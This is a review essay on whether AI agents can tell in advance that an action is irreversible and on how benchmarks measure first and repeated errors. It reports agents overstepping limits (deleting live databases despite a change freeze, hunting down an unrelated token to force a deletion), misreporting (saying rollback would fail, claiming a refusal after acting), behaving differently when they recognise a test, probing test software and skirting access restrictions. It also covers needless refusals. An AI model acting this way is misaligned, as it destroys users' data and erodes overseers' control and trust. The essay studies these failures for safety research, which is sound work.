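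*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests coding agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agents discover only as they work. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were useful and the share of problems that the agent asked about, so unnecessary questions lower it. An agent that asks ten questions and covers four of five problems gets 0.53, while one that asks three useful questions and covers three of the five gets 0.75.

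Some agents didn't notice that their instructions were incomplete and were confidently wrong. Others recognized that they were uncertain but made the error anyway, or asked vague questions. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of the score improved its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks. This is encouraging, but the test measures how agents handle incomplete instructions, so a good score doesn't show that an agent will ask before doing something harmful.

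Agents can also learn not to ask. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete a file the user had added that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to just do it. The agent then saved a note that this user did not want to approve actions, "even for irreversible actions", though the user had said nothing about irreversible actions in general. In a later task, the user asked the agent to remove a step that reapplied a storage system's access policy. Without the note, the agent behaved safely in all ten runs, for example by first warning that the change could leave the system with looser restrictions.

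Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to the investment association CFA UK, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so much of the oversight depended on the agent's questions.

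According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only before such actions would ask 8,000 questions in a million actions, a quarter of the 32,000 in the simplest case above. But it would have to recognize that an action was irreversible before taking it.

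## Can an agent tell in advance whether an action can be undone?

An agent can partly learn to recognize irreversible actions through practice. The cleaning robot, for example, can practice getting back from places it has already reached and use this experience to estimate its chances of getting back from the next one.

### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies at the same time, a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return the robot to its starting point. Before the robot takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the program checks $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, an estimate of the reward the reset policy would earn after that action. If the reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability of getting back. When it falls below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes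 over. Suppose a robot is moving along a table marked with numbered squares, and the far end is so slippery that its estimated chance of getting back from square ten is only 30%. With a threshold of 40%, it turns back at square nine.

In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck with half the usual number of manual resets. A robot running near a cliff needed about a tenth of the usual number and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. The estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the program combined 20 neural networks. With only one network, the arm failed to learn the pushing task.

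Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used the order of events to estimate whether an action can be undone. They trained a program on unlabeled recordings to predict which of two observations came first. If a robot appears on square three before square four about as often as after it, it can probably move both ways. If it always appears on the table before it appears on the floor, the fall is probably irreversible. In one test, an agent learned its task without spoiling any grass, but the program had first been trained on recordings of an agent that moved at random.

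The order of recorded events can mislead the program about whether an action can be undone. Moving right looks irreversible if the recorded robot always cleaned from left to right, and falling off the table looks reversible if its owner always put it back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the program compares only events within a fixed time window, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. The paper instead uses a running estimate of reversibility, together with a procedure for rolling back bad steps.

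Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, estimate the chance of future harm directly. When that chance exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy steers the robot to a nearby safe state, which is often easier than returning to the start. Their method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per safety violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a real surgical robot.

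The method first needed examples of accidents, and it did much worse without them. To collect these, the researchers deliberately steered the surgical robot toward obstacles, and 649 of its 6,000 recorded steps involved a violation. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbors, 363 of 20,000 steps did.

Foreseeing harm also did not always prevent it. In more than 95% of the violations in the block task, the recovery policy had already taken over. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a person when the recovery policy takes over. On the surgical robot, by contrast, the recovery policy had not taken over before any of the violations.

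According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, judging whether an action is reversible is difficult because it takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which a standard reinforcement learner doesn't have. These methods let a learner acquire some of that knowledge, but mostly from errors that it or another agent has already made.

### A price on lost options

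An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state could not make an omelette, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. If the agent is instead penalized for losing the ability to return, the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so after breaking the first vase it has no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty $\beta d$ from the agent's reward, where $d$ measures how many options it has destroyed:

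$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is a *baseline* state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all $|\mathcal S|$ states.

Suppose a room has ten places for the robot and one vase, which is either intact or broken, making 20 states. Breaking the vase puts the ten states with an intact vase out of reach, so $d = 0.5$. With $\beta = 10$, the robot loses 5 points for breaking the vase, so it will take a detour that loses only 2 to avoid breaking it. If an omelette earns 50 points, the robot will still break the eggs, because the penalty can never exceed 10.

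The measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases only slightly more than breaking two. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking $k$ vases gives $d = 1-2^{-k}$. The penalty is 5 points for one vase, 7.5 for two, and just under 10 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could achieve them. If there are a hundred goals, each to keep a different vase intact, the penalty for breaking all the vases is a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals made an agent cautious.

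The choice of baseline also affects what an agent does. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a customer was about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent that compared the present with its starting state took the dish away, because eating the sushi was irreversible. In another test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. An agent that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. An agent that compared each action only with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

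Even that baseline fails where doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a car crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent judged against that outcome would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The experiments also used small grids and a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Without such a simulator, an agent might not know that a vase on a conveyor belt is going to break.

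### Labels for tools

Software agents act through a limited number of tools, so people can write down in advance what each tool does. Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into their five classes and suggest a rule for each class. The examples below are partly theirs.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Act |
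| Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Impossible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

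An action counts as restorable only if it meets all three earlier conditions (a full record, the authority to restore it and no outside observers). An unknown tool counts as irreversible.

A draft registry covers 536 tools, 203 of which do more than read data. It lists 115 of those 203 (57%) as irreversible. Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8% is a share of actions, whereas the registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it.

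The labels are uncertain. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample of 150 tools with the help of an AI system and rated 148 of them. These ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The draft listed 31 of the sampled tools as restorable, but only 2 received that rating in the review. Two careful readings of the same scale can therefore differ on about half the tools, partly because they rest on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. The comparison can't show which ratings are right, because Sufi mostly approved the AI system's suggestions and wasn't an independent judge.

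Whether an action can be undone can also depend on circumstances that aren't clear from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. They also tested the documented way to undo a saved change in the version-control program Git. It restored the files, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions, it deleted the record of that merge.

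### Looking for the inverse

A program can also look for a way to undo each action when the agent proposes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from a handwritten list of which tools undo which others. For each proposed change, the program searches this list for a sequence of undoing steps and gives each step a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the list author's confidence in it. A step that only compensates scores $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is what the agent can't get back, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, a compensating step scores 0.81.

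A sequence scores only as high as its least reversible step, so one irreversible step reduces the score to zero. POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.80 or can't be completely undone.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business and mostly fell in the others. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 0.66 to 0.54. In the shop, POLAR often blocked the return of delivered goods, even though a customer may well have asked for the return.

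A further test suggests that the search itself may have contributed little. One version of the program accepted only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet Qwen3-8B gained 0.087 with it and 0.080 with the full version. The experiments measured completed tasks, not how much harm either version prevented.

Other systems act first and arrange for repair. They borrow from database *sagas*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps, each paired with another that compensates for it. If step five fails, the program compensates for steps four, three, two and one, in that order. As Kang and colleagues describe it, SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, saves a checkpoint before each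 group of actions and logs what it does. If the actions make the fault worse, a separate undo agent reverses them.

These systems don't have to predict whether an action will go wrong, but somebody still has to know how to compensate for it if it does. The systems also have to notice the failure, and tests of recovery after faults can show whether they do.

*Revisable by Design* considers how far back an agent should go when its user changes the instructions. Suppose the agent has researched restaurants, booked a table and emailed the guests when the user decides on a barbecue instead. The agent should find the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and is hard to undo, which here is the booking. It keeps everything before the booking, undoes or compensates for the rest, and makes a new plan. This removes the conflict without wasting more work than necessary.

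In experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, this rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting over. The results were about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The simulated tools came with correct labels showing whether each action was reversible, so the experiments did not test whether an agent could produce those labels itself.

The paper also argues that no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating for an action once the agent has taken it. This follows from the paper's definitions. In practice, it means designers can reduce the cost only by giving agents tools whose effects are easier to undo, or by postponing the irreversible steps.

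### What it is worth to wait

Economists can calculate the value of postponing an irreversible action. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision maker who expects to learn more should be less willing to go ahead now with irreversible development, such as building on a natural area, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open until the information arrives the *quasi-option value*.

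Suppose an agent can delete an old archive that costs $10 a month to store. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for the archive next month, in which case it will be worth $150. Otherwise it will be worthless. The agent considers costs and benefits over two months.

- If it deletes the archive now, it saves $10 in each month, $20 in total.
- If it must decide now and keeps the archive for both months, the expected benefit is 10% of $150, or $15.
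- If it waits until it knows about the audit, it saves nothing in the first month. It then keeps the archive if the auditor wants it and deletes it otherwise, for an expected benefit of 0.1 × $150 + 0.9 × $10 = $24.

An agent that compares only deleting the archive now, worth $20, with keeping it for good, worth $15, will delete it. Waiting to decide is worth $24, which is more than either. The quasi-option value is what the chance to decide later adds to keeping the archive, $24 − $15 = $9. This is more than the $5 advantage of deleting now over keeping it for good.

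An undo facility can be worth even more. If the agent can move the archive to slower storage for $2 in the first month, it saves $8 at once and can still decide later, for a total of $32. By this calculation, paying up to $12 for the facility would be better than deleting the archive immediately.

If the chance of an audit were below about 7%, the agent would do better to delete the archive now than to wait. The calculation assumes that the information arrives whether or not the agent acts. At the two chutes, the robot learns nothing by waiting, so waiting has no quasi-option value. An agent that doesn't know about audits would assign them zero probability and delete the archive.

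### Where reversibility is the wrong test

Many irreversible actions are harmless, and many are what the agent was asked to do. An agent that can't send a message or accept returned goods is of little use to a shop. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, and found that the agent would have needed to ask for approval 1,904 times. The agent had completed its task in 770 of those runs, and only 119 of these would have needed no approval. Users who have to approve so many ordinary actions may stop reading the requests.

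Some reversible actions do great harm before anyone reverses them. An agent can cut off a hospital's electricity and restore it ten minutes later, but a patient on a ventilator may have died in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi include changes to availability among the actions that are hard to recover from. That would cover this case, but not every harm of this kind.

Making a folder private again or deleting a public message can't make a stranger forget what they have already read. Reading a web page can also disclose private data, because the request can carry that data in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval before every change would have stopped 18 of them. A second rule, which also required approval before the agent contacted outside addresses once it had read any data, would have stopped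 all 29. Stopping the additional 11 depended on treating web reading as a possible leak. In the runs without an attack, the second rule required only nine more approvals than the first.

An agent can also mistake a reversible action for an irreversible one, for example if it doesn't know that a deleted database can be restored from a backup. That error only makes the agent too cautious. A hazard that nobody has recognized is more dangerous, because an action may look easy to undo when some of its effects are unknown. A spray can manufacturer in 1960 could have stopped production at any time, but the gases it had already released would have stayed in the air for decades.

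## How are first errors and repeated errors measured?

Benchmarks for safe exploration usually measure the total harm an agent does or the harm its final policy does. Neither measure shows how many hazards the agent had to encounter or how often it repeated an error.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, presents a set of small grid games. The agent sees a reward, while the experimenters score it with a hidden measure that includes safety. In one game, the agent must cross an island without touching the water, even while learning, and a sensor gives its distance from the water. In another, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and if the box ends up in a corner, the agent can never get it out.

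Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Simulated robots move around rooms that contain dangerous or fragile objects, and Safety Gym records a cost for each harmful contact, separately from the reward. It reports the final policy's reward and cost, and a *cost rate*, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), added more robots and tasks that involve several agents or rely on camera images.

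The cost rate matters because testing only the final policy can miss thousands of violations made during training. Suppose two robots each train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. One breaks a vase in each of its first 3,000 episodes and none after that, while the other breaks 20 vases in total. Neither breaks anything in 100 test episodes afterward, so they look equally safe. But their cost rates over training are 0.0003 and 0.000002 per step, so the first robot's is 150 times higher.

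Even the cost rate doesn't separate first errors from repeat errors. The 3,000 broken vases could come from 3,000 different hazards, with the robot learning from every error, or from a single hazard that took it 3,000 errors to learn. To count the repeat errors, researchers would have to label each hazard, count the hazards that caused harm at least once, and subtract that number from the total number of errors.

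### When the agent doesn't know whether its action worked

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how software agents recover when something goes wrong. It has 36 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database, with 12 kept for the main test. An agent runs each workflow twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with an injected fault. The main fault is a lost confirmation. For example, a payment service charges a customer $1,200, but the connection drops before the agent finds out. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

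An agent that fails with the fault might have failed without it too. Sah and colleagues therefore measure recovery only among the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\sum_i C_iF_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded in the normal run of pair $i$. $F_i$ is 1 if it also reached the goal despite the fault, with no duplicate or missing effects.

In 2,880 pairs of runs, the agents succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs. Among the pairs where they had shown they could do the task, they recovered in only 46.72%. Naive retry repeats a failed request up to three times, and it produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of the runs with a fault. Sah and colleagues also tried *idempotency keys*, labels that let a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. The share of runs with duplicate effects fell only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12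 services checked the keys.

Sah and colleagues used two small open models in the main study, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). In an extension, they ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 through a commercial service.

| | Small Llama models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a fault | 83.54% | 80.69% | 77.71% |
| Recovery with naive retry | 42.77% | 21.08% | 21.89% |
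| Runs with duplicates, naive retry | 53.33% | 65.62% | 51.25% |

The newer models seem to recover less often, but 12 workflows are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate is about 3% to 44%. The rates also depend heavily on the software around the model. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services check the keys, the two newer models recovered in 97.24% of cases and caused no duplicates.

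The timing of the fault matters too. When the connection failed before anything had changed, these two models recovered in 78.44% of cases with naive retry. When it failed partway through a change, naive retry never worked, though the researchers could test this in only four workflows. Checking the system's state before retrying worked in one of the four, where the agent could see what had already happened and had a safe way to continue.

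A double charge in UndoBench counts here as a first error, not a repeated one, because the first charge was correct and the second did the harm. Every run starts afresh, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent that has charged one customer twice will do the same to the next.

### Making the same mistake again

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied errors that agents made without any injected fault. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of desktop and web tasks. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help, typically in two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%.

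They also looked at pairs of errors in which the agent had corrected the earlier one. It corrected the later error in 76.0% of pairs of the same type and 47.5% of pairs of different types. The agent may have learned from the earlier correction, or some types of error may be easier to correct. In either case, the agent had repeated a type of error in the same-type pairs, so the higher rate reflects more frequent correction, not better avoidance.

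*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures repetition within a run more directly. Its *exact repeat rate* is the share of failed tool calls that are identical to a call that has already failed in the same run. A second rate also counts calls that differ only in spacing or argument order, so an agent can't lower it by reformatting a call. Software that blocked repeated calls cut the exact rate from 31% to 8% for small language models, and the second rate fell by the same amount. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect.

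For robots, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, define an *error recurrence rate*. A model controlling a simulated household robot reads a record of earlier events, such as a failed attempt to open a locked top drawer, and then has to use a drawer. Over $N$ episodes, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\Big(1,\frac{E_i}{\max(1,K_i)}\Big),$$

where $E_i$ is the number of distinct errors that recur in episode $i$ and $K_i$ is the number of decisions that depend on memory. If ten episodes have two such decisions each, and the robot repeats one known error in four of them, the rate is 20%.

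Some tasks test near variants. In one, the record shows people correcting the robot until it puts a knife and a spoon in a drawer, and the robot then has to decide where a fork goes. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest commercial model tested, averaged a 64.2% success rate across the benchmark, which also includes tasks about where objects are. The recurrence rate doesn't measure only repeated failures, because it also counts going to an object's old location as an error, and trying to open a locked drawer does no harm.

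*ProbeAgent* (2026) creates new tasks similar to those an agent has failed. If an agent analyzes a data file but forgets to save the result, the new task may be to query a database and save the result. Another model then judges whether the agent makes the same omission. This shows how general the weakness is. Researchers could also measure learning by running such tasks before and after the agent has had a chance to learn from the failure.

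Kansal and colleagues measured repeated errors by giving agents the same task again, which can't show whether a lesson transfers to other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues compared descriptions of failures across tasks.

### Destructive actions by recent models

AI companies also test for destructive actions before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete data. OpenAI's agents were more likely to attempt this when they found edits the user had made. The company therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and developed a test of whether the model preserved them.

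OpenAI reports that on its similar test for the next generation of models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting data and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. The combined score is more informative because an agent can avoid overwriting data by doing nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more kinds of harm. The agents worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, and every task had a safe solution. The table gives the share of harmful outcomes, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

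| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

This is a large improvement, but an action can be irreversible without being destructive. Astra destroyed nothing but still leaked data in more than 4% of cases, and leaks are usually irreversible. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures, just as a series of trials without damage doesn't prove that an action is safe.

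Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic found signs in its internal activity that it represents these actions as wrong while taking them. Counting such actions as first errors would be misleading, because the model has already learned that they are wrong but takes them anyway.

Testers have to check what an agent did as well as what it reports. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found some that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In a test from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a user's request to cancel something matched more than one record. In 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with the cancellation, its final message mentioned the other match, too late to undo the cancellation.

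*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures how well agents repair harm that has already happened. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 scenarios in which an agent has, for example, exposed personal data or misconfigured a system. A person compares two attempts to repair the damage and picks the better one.

### An invented hazard

To test first errors on a novel hazard, researchers need one that the agent can't have read about. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, made up a rule under which reading a record can be an irreversible mistake. The agent may read some records and then travel back once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true.

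In one of the 60 small worlds, a dance can take place only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van when it left. The agent can travel back in time and load the head. It can also look at a photo taken an hour after the van left. There is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still on its stand, in which case the agent can no longer load it. Looking at the photo first therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

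Zhang tested models in 30 worlds with a harmful record of this kind. DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. A general reminder that reading can make some changes impossible cut their harmful reads by a third to a half. Placing the same reminder beside every record, harmful or not, cut their rates to 6% or less. These three models could evidently work out the danger, but often didn't before they read the record.

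The test also detects needless caution, because in other worlds the agent has to read a certain record to succeed. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read it in 89% to 99% of runs. But the rule is part of the instructions, so the test measures whether agents can infer a hazard from a rule. The runs don't share memory, so the test can't measure repeated errors.

### What a complete test would separate

Suppose researchers invent an office program in which closing a ticket permanently deletes any attached files, and mention this only deep in the manual. They test 100 agents and restore the files after each step, but the agents keep their memories throughout.

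1. Each agent has to close a ticket with attachments. If 60 of them lose the files, the first-error rate is 60%.
2. Those 60 agents get another ticket with attachments. If 12 lose the files again, the repeat rate is 20%.
3. They have to archive a project, which also deletes attachments. If 30 lose the files, the lesson failed to transfer to this near variant in 50% of cases.
4. They have to close a ticket with no attachments. If 15 refuse, 25% are needlessly cautious.

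The researchers also need a comparison group that goes straight to the last two steps. If half of these agents lose files when they archive the project, the other agents learned nothing useful about archiving from their earlier error. If a quarter of the comparison group refuse to close the harmless ticket, the other agents' refusals probably have nothing to do with the error.

The score also has to account for reversibility. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) scores mild, reversible disruption at 50 and significant, hard-to-reverse harm at 100. This scale combines severity and reversibility, which Waghmare and Sufi keep separate, so it has no obvious score for a small but permanent loss.

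| Benchmark or study | First errors on new hazards | Repeat errors | Near variants | Needless caution | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Not separated | Not separated | No | As lost reward | In one game |
| Safety Gym | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | As lost reward | No |
| Sah and colleagues | Known faults | No | No | As missing effects | Labels only |
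| Duan and colleagues | No | Same type, same run | No | No | Whether the agent recovers |
| Liang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *ProbeAgent* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang | Yes, from a stated rule | No | No | Before any error | Within a run |
| *AgentAbstain* | Known hazards | No | No | Before any error | Irreversible actions |
| OpenAI, Astra tests | Mostly known hazards | No | No | No | By type of harm |

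None of these tests compares an agent's caution before and after an error, so none can detect the hot stove effect. None waits for an agent to make its first error on an invented hazard and then tests the same agent again on that hazard and on a close variant. The tests with serious, irreversible actions don't measure learning, and the ones that measure repeated errors use harmless failures, such as a locked drawer.

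### Why the scores may mislead

Most of the hazards in these tests are familiar. People have written for decades about commands that delete whole folders. *SEAM* (2026) uses everyday dangers such as allergies and drug interactions, which an agent can spot only by combining two harmless-looking facts. A good score on such hazards doesn't show how an agent would handle a hazard that nobody has described.

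A model may even have practiced for the test, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with its simulated user. OpenAI wrote some of its tests for Astra after training had ended, so Astra can't have practiced on them. In one, agents ran into warnings and access restrictions during low-stakes office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Access restrictions are hardly a new kind of situation, though. Tests with invented rules are better in this respect, but the rules may stop being new once researchers publish them and later models train on the text.

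A model may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem that OpenAI discusses in Astra's system card. Suppose a model causes harm in 2% of ordinary tasks, recognizes 80% of tests and never causes harm in those. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model is careless because it thinks nothing is real. Agents do sometimes probe the testing software. Such attempts made up 22 of the 27 risky actions that reviewers flagged in *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain computer systems. Another three actions were destructive, including the deletion of live database files.

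More realistic tests should be harder to recognize as tests. OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

The last problem is that the experimenters can reverse every error. UndoBench sends its wire transfers to a simulated bank, and a Safety Gym robot starts the next episode undamaged. Without such resets, researchers couldn't count repeat errors, because a robot that broke at its first collision would never have a second. But resets can also make the worse agent look better.

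Suppose two robots each have 100 collisions in 100,000 steps. One collides every 1,000 steps, and the other has all 100 collisions in its first 200 steps. Their cost rates are the same, and the second robot looks safer when we compare their final policies, because it has learned to avoid collisions. But if a collision destroys the robot, the first lasts 1,000 steps and the second lasts about two.

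## How many first errors must the overseers of deployed AI agents expect?

Researchers can restore everything an agent breaks in a test. Outside tests, recovery depends on which copies of the data exist and whether the agent can erase them too. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted data their users wanted to keep.

### Four deletions

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The project was under a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune reported that it nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the change wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The hazard predates coding agents. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its live database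 by mistake, and several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was working in a test version of the system when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent's rules banned destructive commands in the version-control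 program Git unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, but it is very similar to the actions the rule banned.

Railway's documentation already warned that the command deleted a volume permanently. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost their data by using it on the wrong volume, apparently without an AI agent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee explained that deletions made through the company's website had a 48-hour recovery window, but that this command bypassed it.

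Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the command had also made the customer's own backups appear unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, Railway told another customer, davidmreed, that it was unable to recover data from user-initiated deletions.

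The third case, from September 2026, rests on a developer's Reddit post that is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of the developer's files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten similar jobs had gone well. The eleventh involved a test copy containing 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that only point to another folder. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the live files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, but the job required deleting only about 7,300.

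Git kept a list of the file names but lost the contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup. Their criticism was reasonable because Claude Code had destroyed personal files before. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation that it had deleted most of a user's Mac by accidentally including the user's home folder in a deletion command.

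In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old class notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had deleted a year of notes and the syllabus for his current course. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude admitted the error before Baude noticed it, and that he recovered everything through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports the recovery.

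PocketOS and Baude got their data back because another company held copies that the agent's commands did not erase. The developer's Git history was on the same machine as the files, so the agent destroyed both.

### Were these hazards new?

Whether PocketOS suffered a first error depends on who is counted as learning from the same mistakes. Crane had never lost data this way, but other Railway customers had. If Railway had extended its 48-hour window for undoing deletions to the command within ten days of the loss on April 13, Crane could have recovered the data, but Railway made that change only after the PocketOS case.

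The number of first errors also depends on how broadly we define the hazard. Agents had deleted the wrong data many times, and the models' training data certainly included accounts of such accidents. But the agents didn't know local facts, such as that a particular token could delete live data or that certain folders were pointers. The way each accident happened may therefore have been new, even though the general hazard was familiar.

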